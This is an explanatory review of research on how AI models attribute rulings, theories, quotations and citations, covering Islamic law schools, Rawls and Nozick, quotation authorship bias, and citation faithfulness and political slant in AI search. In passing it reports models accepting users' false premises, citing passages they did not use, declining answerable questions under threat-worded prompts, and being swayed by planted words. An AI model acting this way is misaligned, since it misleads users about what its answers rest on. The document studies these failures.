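Islamic law suits this kind of test especially well. Sunni Muslims recognise four main schools as valid, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, even though the schools often rule differently on the same act. Reference works set out these differences topic by topic. Attribution also matters to the people who ask, because a Maliki who unknowingly follows a Hanbali ruling may be doing something that Maliki jurists don't accept.

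### One question, two rulings

In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) built a test from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a standard reference work on Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh). One question is whether Muslims should hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet Muhammad once prayed this way for the Najashi, the king of Abyssinia, and the schools disagree about what follows from that.

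| School | Ruling | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanafi | Not prescribed | The prayer was a special privilege of the Prophet |
| Maliki | Not prescribed | The prayer was a special privilege of the Prophet |
| Shafi'i | Prescribed | Two authentic reports establish it, and a claim of privilege needs evidence |
| Hanbali | Prescribed | Two authentic reports establish it, and a claim of privilege needs evidence |

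Most tests name a school and ask for its ruling, which is easier than identifying the school from a ruling. The question "What is the Maliki ruling?" has one right answer, but the ruling "not prescribed" could come from either a Hanafi or a Maliki. Both schools also give the same reason for it, so the accurate label would name both.

Even in that direction, a model can score well without knowing which school holds which ruling. Suppose it has learned only one ruling per topic and repeats it whichever school the user names. It will be right for two of the four schools on the funeral prayer, and for all four wherever the schools agree. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, it would score 75%. Atif and colleagues record whether the schools agree on each question, but their published scores combine the two kinds, so those scores reflect general knowledge of Islamic law as well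 as attribution.

### How often models give the right school's ruling

The test has 120 questions in both Arabic and English, with a reference answer for each school, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o drafted the pairs from rulings that the researchers extracted, and Arabic speakers reviewed the drafts. Six models answered the questions from memory. GPT-4o graded every answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong, and its grades agreed with those of human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

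The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the three best models. Fanar is a small model built for Arabic and English.

| Model | Hanafi (English) | Hanbali (English) | Shafi'i (English) | Maliki (English) | All (English) | All (Arabic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

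The other three models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, got between 15% and 24% fully correct in English and less than 10% in Arabic.

Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o does best on Hanafi rulings because the web contains more Hanafi material. They say only GPT-4o has this gap, but their figures show one almost as large for Gemini. Alternatively, the Hanafi reference answers may be more accurate, because the researchers knew that school best and corrected several entries where they noticed mistakes. More accurate reference answers should have raised Fanar's Hanafi score too, but Fanar did no better on Hanafi questions than on the rest. Uneven training data is the likelier cause, but nobody has tested it.

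Although the encyclopedia is in Arabic, GPT-4o did worse in Arabic than in English. Most of the drop came from answers that were partly rather than fully correct, and its share of completely wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. An answer could lose the top grade for being incomplete or just for including extra relevant information. Gemma 2 9B got much worse, with 38% of its answers wrong in English and 58% in Arabic.

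Atif and colleagues also tested abstention on a tenth of the questions. They told the models to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt and threatened them with jail for mistakes. In Arabic, Gemini declined about 90% of the questions and got almost none of the others wrong, which Atif and colleagues count in its favour. But without the warning, only 23% of its Arabic answers had been completely wrong, so it probably declined many questions it could have answered at least in part. In English it declined only 20% and got 40% wrong. Fanar declined 25% of the English questions after this warning and 4% after a sterner one. These percentages are rough because there were 48 questions per language, but abstention that varies so much with the language and the threat doesn't reliably show what a model knows.

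Newer models do much better, at least when they can choose from a list. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on multiple-choice questions in Arabic, including 3,200 on Islamic law. In 820 of these, the model had to pick a named school's ruling, and the wrong options included other schools' rulings, so repeating one ruling for every school wouldn't work. Gemini 3 Flash got 89.1% of the 3,200 right and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 45.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Giving another school's ruling was still one of the three recurring errors the researchers found.

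The multiple-choice format probably explains much of the improvement. GPT-4o scored 78.5% on these questions, compared with 28% fully correct on the open Arabic questions from the Kuwaiti encyclopedia. The two tests cover different material, but a model that can recognise the Maliki ruling among four options may not produce it without them, and chatbot users seldom supply options.

Abdelaal and colleagues also asked 800 questions without naming a school, such as "What is the ruling on this?", and offered one school's ruling as each option, so every option was correct in some school. Gemini 3 Flash chose the four schools about equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5 departed significantly from an even split after correcting for testing 26 models. That can't be right if GPT-5.1's figure comes from all 800 questions, because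 a share of 35.6% would give a chi-squared statistic of at least 48, and about 15 would be enough to pass their corrected threshold. The evidence for GPT-5.1's preference may therefore be stronger than the paper concludes. A viewpoint label would help a Maliki user of such a model, who would otherwise get quite a few Hanbali rulings with nothing to mark them as Hanbali.

### Books, jurists and false labels

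*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) covers more than rulings and more than the four Sunni schools. An expert in Islamic law extracted questions and answers from 38 books spanning about 1,200 years and seven schools, including the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia Islam. The team turned these into 718 items across 13 tasks. Nine models answered them from memory, and OpenAI's o3 graded their answers against the expert's.

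GPT-5 came first with 67.7% correct, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B came last with 31.0%. Small tasks can skew these totals, because every task counts equally and the one comparing schools has only five questions. GPT-5 got one of the five right without worked examples in its prompt and three with them. Those two extra answers added about 3 points to its total, more than the 2.2-point overall gain that the examples appeared to bring.

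Scores on single tasks are more useful. The table shows the percentage correct when the prompt included worked examples.

| Task | Questions | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the school a book belongs to | 49 | 92 | 90 | 27 |
| Name a book's author | 48 | 83 | 90 | 21 |
| Name any other jurist whose opinion the book mentions | 83 | 47 | 35 | 19 |
| List the conditions for a rule | 34 | 47 | 38 | 9 |
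| Explain the rationale of a rule | 63 | 78 | 75 | 35 |

The best models can identify which school a book belongs to, which a library catalogue would also show, but they are much worse at identifying whom the book cites. They do fairly well at explaining a rationale, although a student would find that harder than either task. Elmahjub and colleagues think this is because a model can discuss general principles in many acceptable ways, while a list of conditions or a jurist's name is either right or wrong. This is a problem for viewpoint labels because a fluent explanation of a school's reasoning may lead readers to trust the names that come with it, even when they are wrong.

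The models rarely declined to answer. On the question about other jurists, GPT-5 declined 1% of the time and hallucinated 41% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 27% of the time and hallucinated 24%. The grading counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, so GPT-5 didn't necessarily invent a jurist in 41% of its answers. Claude named fewer jurists correctly, but a reader who can't check the names might well prefer Claude.

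Elmahjub and colleagues describe an error about *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for later delivery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to list the conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for such a sale, according to a manual by the jurist al-Quduri. The reference answer has six conditions. The model gave four acceptable ones. It also listed the availability of the goods and a stated place of delivery, which are not in the reference answer, and the grader treated both as fabrications. This may be too harsh, since Hanafi jurists commonly report that Abu Hanifa did require a place of delivery for goods that are costly to transport. Where scholars legitimately differ, open questions are hard to grade unless the test states exactly what the answer should cover. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) point this out about their own questions on classical Islamic scholarship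 in *IslamicTurathBench*.

Users sometimes supply a wrong label. Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 51 questions that each contained a mistake. In one, they called a well-known Hanafi work a "major Maliki work" and asked how its organisation exemplifies Maliki methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the mistake in 4 questions, GPT-5 in 9, Grok 4 in 13, DeepSeek R1 in 31 and GPT-OSS-120B in 44. A model that accepts the mistake will produce a plausible account of Maliki features in a Hanafi book, and the user will come away surer of the wrong attribution.

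### Rawls, Nozick and the generic egalitarian

Political philosophy has no encyclopedia of agreed rulings, so a test has to rely on judges who know the theories. Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI* (2025), chose John Rawls and Robert Nozick, whose views differ sharply. Rawls argued that people should choose the rules of society as if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He thought they would then allow inequalities only under fair equality of opportunity and only if the worst-off benefit most. He called the second condition the difference principle. Nozick replied that any distribution, however unequal, is just if people acquired their property justly and exchanged it voluntarily.

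Asking a model to summarise these theories would mostly test memory, so Asghari and Biały invented a world of thinking triangles, squares and pentagons. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its number of angles. The researchers asked seven models what would make this world just according to Rawls, or according to Nozick. The models were mostly leading open models as of December 2024, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asghari and Biały graded the answers as they would student essays, for recall of the theory, application to the shapes, and reflection on the answer.

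All seven models recalled Rawls correctly, but only four fully recalled Nozick. Five applied Rawls's theory properly and four applied Nozick's. Qwen2.5-7B credited Nozick with "justice as fairness" and the difference principle, both of which are Rawls's. Llama 3.1 8B credited Nozick with the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible, which is also Rawls's. The larger Llama 3.3 70B described Nozick as promoting non-discrimination, a concept he doesn't use.

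QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did best. Applying the difference principle, it first proposed compensating the shapes with many angles, then revised its answer to allow the triangles' advantage if the Council's decisions benefited pentagons and hexagons. It was also the only model that got credit for reflection. But the prompt never asked for reflection, and models of this type write out such revisions by default, so that credit is weak evidence about the other six models.

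Asghari and Biały suggest that models know Rawls better because other writers cite him more. In every error, the model credited the better-known philosopher with the other's idea. That fits this explanation, but the smaller models made most of the errors, and two philosophers are too few to establish a pattern.

The same test offers some evidence that models reduce a thinker to a stereotype. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled Rawls's theory but then proposed reforms that were egalitarian without being specifically Rawlsian. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were similarly generic. Asghari and Biały note that such answers often used ideas associated with egalitarians or libertarians in general that neither philosopher explicitly endorsed. Labeling such an answer "Rawls" would be wrong, even if a check for left and right would accept it. The evidence is thin because the researchers used their own understanding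 of the theories as the standard and report no measure of agreement between graders. They also say Llama 3.3 70B applied Rawls correctly, yet describe its answers as having little to do with his theory.

### Who wrote this sentence?

Quotations are simpler to attribute, since one person wrote the words. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on AttriBench, a set of short quotations balanced by their authors' fame, race and gender.

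The balancing matters because models recognise famous authors more often, so without it any gap between groups might only reflect fame. Berman and colleagues started from a collection of 500,000 quotations in which 82% of authors were white and 64% were men, and white men had about three times as many Google results as Black women. They measured an author's fame as the logarithm of the number of Google results for the name. They matched each author from the smallest group with authors of similar fame from the other groups, and drew the same number of quotations from each. One version has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and white authors.

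Each model saw every quotation with two different requests, one to identify the author and one only to briefly summarize the context in which the author wrote it. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotations in the first version when asked directly, and for 13.0% when asked about context. Kimi-K2.5 did worse on the direct question, at 22.5%, but better on context, at 16.4%. Five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, were below 10% even on the direct question, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.7%.

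Most people would score far below even these low percentages, though Berman and colleagues give no human score for comparison. The quotations are between 5 and 30 words long, and many are obscure remarks by people who are only moderately well known. The models had no web search, which would find many of these quotations immediately. Berman and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could and set it to "low" for GPT-OSS-120B. Models released since the study may recognise considerably more.

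### When the author goes missing

Berman and colleagues were less interested in wrong names than in missing ones. They call a missing name "suppression", and they measure it in two ways:

omission rate = P(no author named, given a request for context only)

omission rate with the name supplied = P(correct author not named, given a request for context and the correct author in the input)

The researchers supplied the correct name by adding five similar quotations, with their authors, to the prompt. One of the five was always the quotation itself. The table gives both rates in percent. The averages for all 11 models are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

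| Authors | GPT-5.1, quotation only | GPT-5.1, name supplied | 11 models, quotation only | 11 models, name supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 47.1 | 3.6 | 47 | 8 |
| White women | 60.3 | 3.6 | 57 | 9 |
| Black men | 59.8 | 4.6 | 58 | 9 |
| Black women | 63.9 | 3.9 | 61 | 11 |

Given only the quotation, all 11 models omitted white men least often. In the version balanced by race alone, GPT-5.1 omitted 47.5% of white authors, 56.1% of Black authors, 60.2% of Latino authors and 64.5% of Asian authors. When asked directly, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were also about 10 percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group.

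The omission rate counts both quotations whose author the model can identify but doesn't name and quotations whose author it can't identify. Only the first kind fits the word "suppression". In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.1 identified the novelist Alice Walker when asked for the author but left her out when asked for context. When a model can't identify the author, it should leave out the name. GPT-5.1 could identify only about a quarter of the authors, so a large share of its omissions must be of this second kind.

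GPT-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5 name fewer authors when nobody asks for one, but they don't seem to choose the ones they know best. If they left out mainly the authors they were unsure of, the names they did give should be right more often when giving one is optional. When asked for the author, GPT-5.1 gave a name 87% of the time, and about 31% of those names were right. When asked for context, it gave a name only 42% of the time, and again about 31% were right. For Kimi-K2.5, about 25% of the names were right in both cases. The program that searched the answers for authors may have counted some other names, but that is unlikely to explain so close a match.

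Supplying the name cut the average omission rate across the 11 models from about 56% to 9%, and the gap between white men and Black women from about 15 points to about 4. Most of the remaining gap comes from weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, still failed to name 15.3% of white men and 26.4% of Black women. GPT-5.1's remaining differences in the table are too small to be meaningful, especially since the researchers ran it on only 300 quotations per group in this condition. Its gap by race was larger in the other version, with omission rates of 4.2% for white authors and 12.1% for Asian authors.

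The list of quotations and authors may also have worked as a hint that authorship mattered. In a further test, Berman and colleagues asked for the context "mentioning the author if relevant". Every model was close to perfect for every group when the names were also supplied. The request helped somewhat even without the names, but the gaps between groups remained. Developers can therefore do a lot to get their chatbots to credit authors by retrieving the source and asking for the name.

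It's still unclear why the gaps exist. The researchers tried to rule out the most obvious explanation, unequal fame. Counts of authors' names in Dolma, a large public collection of training text, gave fame rankings similar to Google's. For 3,188 of the quotations, they also counted web pages that contained both the full quotation and the author's name. The totals were similar across the four groups, with Black women slightly ahead. But the researchers didn't match authors by profession or period. If more of the white men were essayists and more of the Black women were athletes or actors, other writers could quote two people in books at very different rates even if their names were equally common.

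Models might also guess based on what sort of person would say something, a possibility that Berman and colleagues raise. For example, a model that attributes every stern remark about duty to a Roman emperor would sometimes be right, but it would credit unexpected authors too rarely. The experiment can't separate this kind of stereotyping from ordinary gaps in memory.

### Why an argument is harder to place than a quotation

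A model can identify a famous quotation from its wording alone. Asghari and Biały measured how familiar the wording of several passages was to four of their models using perplexity, which is calculated from the probability that a model gives to each successive word:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 3 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words. The opening of the American Declaration of Independence scored between 1.3 and 1.5. Rawls's statement of his two principles scored between 2.3 and 4.0, while a less famous passage by Rawls scored between 29.6 and 45.5. Models have nearly memorised the statement of the two principles, and the training texts that contain it usually named Rawls.

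At least one model can do this well with sayings of the Prophet. Abdelaal and colleagues asked models which of the six collections canonical for Sunni Muslims a saying came from. They removed the names of the people who had passed it down, and used only sayings that appear in a single collection so that each had exactly one correct source. Gemini 3 Flash was right about 96% of the time when given four options.

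The same argument can be worded in many ways, and several schools often share it. Suppose a text argues that the funeral prayer for an absent person was a privilege of the Prophet. Hanafi and Maliki jurists are equally likely to write this, so the text gives no reason to prefer one label to the other. If a model was trained on twice as many Hanafi books as Maliki ones, it may well answer "Hanafi" anyway. The label would then reflect the training data rather than the text, and the model would label every argument the two schools share as Hanafi. Such an argument does not meet Skinner's condition that the writer could not have found the idea in anybody else.

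Economists of several schools argue that a strict rent cap discourages building. Those schools are more likely to disagree about how large the effect is, or what to do for poor tenants instead, and a short answer may mention neither.

An author's reputation can also sway the label, as the party names did with the Austrian manifestos. To prevent this, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) instructs models to judge only the reasoning in a court opinion and infer nothing from the judge's politics or other cases. The models choose between two philosophical positions on each question. They may select a third option if the evidence is balanced or missing, but not merely because it is implicit. This restriction should produce more labels, but some will rest on very little evidence.

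Abdelaal and colleagues asked models 780 questions about where the schools of Islamic law agree and differ. Among the tests of Islamic law, this set comes closest to testing whether models can attribute an argument that more than one school shares. The best model answered 76.7% correctly, the lowest top score for any type of question on Islamic law. However, the questions name the schools or the topic. A harder test would give a model the argument about the Prophet's privilege with no names attached and count only "Hanafi or Maliki" as fully correct.

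## Does a citation show what the answer was based on?

Models often fail to identify a source from memory, as the tests on quotations and Islamic law showed. Many chatbots therefore search the web and link their sentences to the pages they find. A reader can open a page and check whether it contains the claim, but that alone doesn't show that the model based its answer on the page.

### Three ways a citation can fail

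Suppose a chatbot writes that a strict rent cap discourages building, and cites the city's housing report.

| Problem | What happened | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented source | The city never published such a report | Look for the report |
| Unsupported claim | The report exists but only lists arguments for and against caps | Read the report |
| Unused source | The report does contain the claim, but the model wrote the sentence from memory | Change the report and ask again |

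A citation is correct if the source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model used the source to write it. A reader who checks the citation can catch an invented source or an unsupported claim. But when the source does support the sentence, reading them both can't show whether the model used that source.

Invented sources are mainly a problem when a model cites from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that early versions of ChatGPT, which couldn't search, often produced broken links and made-up titles. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) mentions the New York lawyers whom a court sanctioned in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT made up.

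A model with a search tool is less likely to invent a citation, since it can copy an address from its input, but it still can. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a search tool that returned only ten stored articles per question. One check on the results excluded answers that linked to addresses outside those ten. Those pages may well exist, but the models had no network access, so they can't have read them while answering.

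*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) provides the broadest recent evidence on whether sources support claims. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 18%.

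A sourcing problem could be a claim that the cited page didn't support, an answer without sources, or a statement about sources that was wrong or impossible to verify. So at most 31% of answers had a seriously unsupported claim, and probably fewer.

One of Gemini's answers had several of these problems. Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini attributed part of its answer to a satirical Radio France segment, but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. It also described the gesture as part of Musk's appeal to white supremacists, and attributed this to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page credited "some media outlets" and cited an article behind a paywall, so a reader could not have found out whose opinion this was.

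The study may overstate the problem in ordinary use. The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' material where possible, and an assistant trying to comply might credit a broadcaster wrongly. The figures are also old for such a fast-moving technology. Among answers the BBC rated, the share with any significant problem had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July 2026 news report, still gave the 2025 figures.

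### When a source supports a claim but didn't produce it

Wallat and colleagues set out what a faithful citation requires. Let *s* be a statement in the answer and *A* the set of documents that a search has placed in the model's input. A citation that links *s* to a document *a* is faithful if:

- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

Most earlier evaluations tested only for support, often with a program that checks whether one text implies another. The causal condition is harder to test because an unfaithful citation can look identical to a faithful one. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one document names Berlin as the capital while another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training may produce it without using either document, then cite the first one because it matches. Wallat and colleagues call this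 post-rationalisation. The model might also cite the nightlife document just because it contains the word "Berlin".

By their definition, a model that misreads a document can't cite it faithfully, even if it used the document. It's often clearer to ask separately whether the document supports the answer and whether the model used it, since a model that misreads its sources needs a different fix from one that ignores them.

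Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from the definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or rely on other evidence, which may include its memory. If someone adds irrelevant material, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. Their experiment uses irrelevant material and real questions with answers in Wikipedia. They ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents.

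1. A search program chose five short Wikipedia passages for each question. Command R+ answered the question and cited passages for particular phrases in its answer.
2. The researchers took a cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase.
3. Command R+ answered the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers checked whether the phrase appeared in the new answer, and whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

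The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. The model then cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports no claim, so a model that cites a passage because of it is probably just matching words. This is good evidence that Command R+ often chose citations superficially. But the paper's abstract overstates the result when it describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. The experiment measured how often planting words in a passage could lead the model to cite it, not how many ordinary citations were unfaithful. Command R+ could also cite several passages for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage as well as the right one.

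### Repeating the experiment with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite an altered passage only by dropping its original citation. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

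Altering the input might change citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a run without those words:

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage, with planted words) − P(model cites the passage, without planted words)

The control needed no new runs for passages that the search had returned but the model hadn't cited. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chose its most likely next word, so it would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The control rate is therefore zero. Passages swapped in from unrelated questions did need new runs, and the model cited the unaltered passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

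The control made the most difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Planting lowered the rate at which the model cited these passages anywhere in its answer, from 100% to between 79% and 90%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers had selected passages that the model cited. Without the control, the high rate after planting could be mistaken for an effect of planting. Counting only citations for the planted sentence avoids this problem, and by that count planting did attract citations.

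The table gives the percentage of citations that switched to a retrieved but previously uncited passage when Khan and Bhuyan put the planted words there. They also tested three search agents built from the same Qwen model.

| Question set | Passages from | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
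| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | Other websites | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

They summarise the Qwen results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but across all three Wikipedia sets the planted words attracted 145 of 1,123 citations, which is closer to one in eight. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, possibly because of its web text or longer answers, so a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

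The developers of the three agents had trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. If this training also taught models to cite honestly, the agents should follow planted words less often than the original Qwen model. None did significantly better on any question set. R-Search did worse on all four, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. This makes sense, because the reward did not depend on the citation, so an agent could cite the wrong passage and still receive the full reward.

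Khan and Bhuyan's data don't rule out a modest benefit from rewarding correct answers, although they conclude that it "buys nothing in citation faithfulness". They could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval includes an improvement of 6.9 points, which would eliminate about half the problem. Giving the agents fixed passages made the comparison fair, but they had learned to run their own searches and might cite differently when they choose what to read.

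These percentages don't measure the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Suppose a model wrote 40 of 100 sentences from memory and attached a suitable passage to each one afterwards. If the planted words attracted the citations for 13 of those 40 sentences and 1 of the other 60, the experiment would give a figure of 14%, although 40% of the original citations were unfaithful. Or suppose the model used the right passage for all 100 sentences, but the planted words attracted 14 citations in the second run. The figure would again be 14%, although every original citation was faithful.

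Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could count as following instructions, because their prompt told the model to use only the passages and they had planted some of the claim's words in that one. They didn't check by hand how often this reading was plausible. The experiment does show that a citation can depend on where a few words appear, even when a better passage is available.

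### Inside a model that cites

Van Dort and Heuss looked for the causes of citation inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and ran each question twice. One run included a document with the answer, and the other included a sentence of the same form about something else. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. After each copy they measured *D*, the strength of the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

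score = (*D* after copying − *D* with irrelevant document) ÷ (*D* with relevant document − *D* with irrelevant document)

A score of 1 means that the copied values fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means that they had no effect.

Whether the model cited depended on more than one component. First, the model seems to mark the name "Uganda" in the document and pass that mark to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was worded identically in both runs, copying the internal values at that one name between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, while restoring one typically brought back only 10% to 30%. This suggests that several conditions must all hold before the model cites.

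If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the model's internal values at the answer, "Kampala", should have strongly affected the decision to cite, but they were not among the values that affected it most. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision relies heavily on shallow cues, such as a name that appears in both the document and the question. The decision may happen in parallel with the process that produces the answer instead of resulting from it.

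The evidence for separate processes is still weak, because the researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers. Their irrelevant documents also contained neither the matching name nor the answer, so it's hard to tell which omission stopped the model from citing them. A document stating only that Uganda borders Kenya would better test whether a matching name is enough for the model to cite it.

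They corrected some citations by changing the strength of the components they had found. Multiplying the components' output by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly omitted, with a negligible effect on its answers. Weakening another group to 0.6 of its normal strength removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On HotpotQA, a harder dataset whose questions require several documents, the model cited exactly the right documents for 0.1% of questions. Strengthening the components raised this to 2.4%.

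These changes made citations more correct, but not necessarily more faithful, because a model can cite relevant documents more often without using them more when it writes. Correct answers on HotpotQA also rose from 55% to 64%, which suggests that the model may have used the documents more, but the researchers didn't test whether the extra correct answers came from the documents.

### Finding a source for an opinion

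All these experiments used questions with factual answers. Post-rationalisation should be easier on a question such as whether to cap rents, because a model can find respectable sources for several conflicting views. A model whose training has inclined it against caps can reach that conclusion first, then find an economist's report that agrees and cite it correctly. A model inclined the other way could do the same with a study that found benefits for tenants. Newspaper columnists do this too, but their readers know they are reading opinion, whereas an answer with a link after every sentence looks more like a summary of the evidence.

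A researcher could test whether the model relied on the city's housing report by changing the report to show that rent caps have no effect on building, then asking about rent caps again. If the model relied on the report, it should become less confident that caps discourage building. If its answer stays the same but cites a different document, the report probably wasn't the reason for the answer. But one report shouldn't necessarily change the answer of a model that has plenty of other evidence, so the test works best when the answer makes a specific claim that only the report could support.

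Even if a model bases every sentence on the document it cites, its choice of documents may be slanted. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outlets' names affect that choice. The researchers gave twelve models, most of them small, three articles about each of 3,855 news events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had them pick one. In some runs, the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged.

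The models' choices shifted noticeably with the outlet names. Most of the larger models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they would choose a right-leaning article if it carried the name of one of those outlets. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

A preference for certain outlets isn't always a fault, since sensible readers also give more weight to reports from newspapers with good records. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. But a reader who sees three accurate citations can't tell that the model passed over an equally good article because of its publisher.

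### The political mix of cited sources

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed 366,087 citations from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity search models, which answered real users' questions between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The table shows the percentage of each company's news citations that went to left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

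| Company | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 26.3 | 72.8 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity | 23.6 | 75.2 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.5 | 85.2 | 0.3 |

(Yang's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but Google's shares would then add up to 102.3%.)

Right-leaning outlets are nearly absent, but the size of the overall slant depends on how outlets are classified. Yang classified them by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared their articles, and counted an outlet as left or right only if its audience leaned strongly that way. By this measure CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* are all centrist. A different rating could put them on the left, which would make the slant look larger.

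Citations were also concentrated on a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. News agencies like these are usually a safe choice for facts, but they are less useful for learning how a tenants' union or a free-market think tank would argue.

These figures can't show whether the models or the search engines behind them caused the slant. If a search returns almost no right-leaning outlets, even an unbiased model will cite almost none. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) reports that ordinary search engines do differ, with Bing and DuckDuckGo returning more right-leaning sources than Google. The figures also don't show what a fair mix would be. Most of the users' questions weren't about politics, and equal shares for left and right would make little sense on a subject that one side's outlets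 had covered less.

User feedback is unlikely to correct the slant. In 1,534 comparisons between two answers that both cited news, Yang found that people tended to prefer the longer answer and that the political leaning of the sources had no significant effect on their choice.

Hagar's experiment separates the model's choice from the search. It used five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning outlets, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Six models answered every question repeatedly, with the articles in varying order. Hagar scored the first three citations in each answer:

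balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles counted

All six models leaned left on average, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With three citations, −0.36 means about one more left-leaning article than right-leaning. These scores are better evidence of a slant in the models' own choices than Yang's figures, because the search results were balanced.

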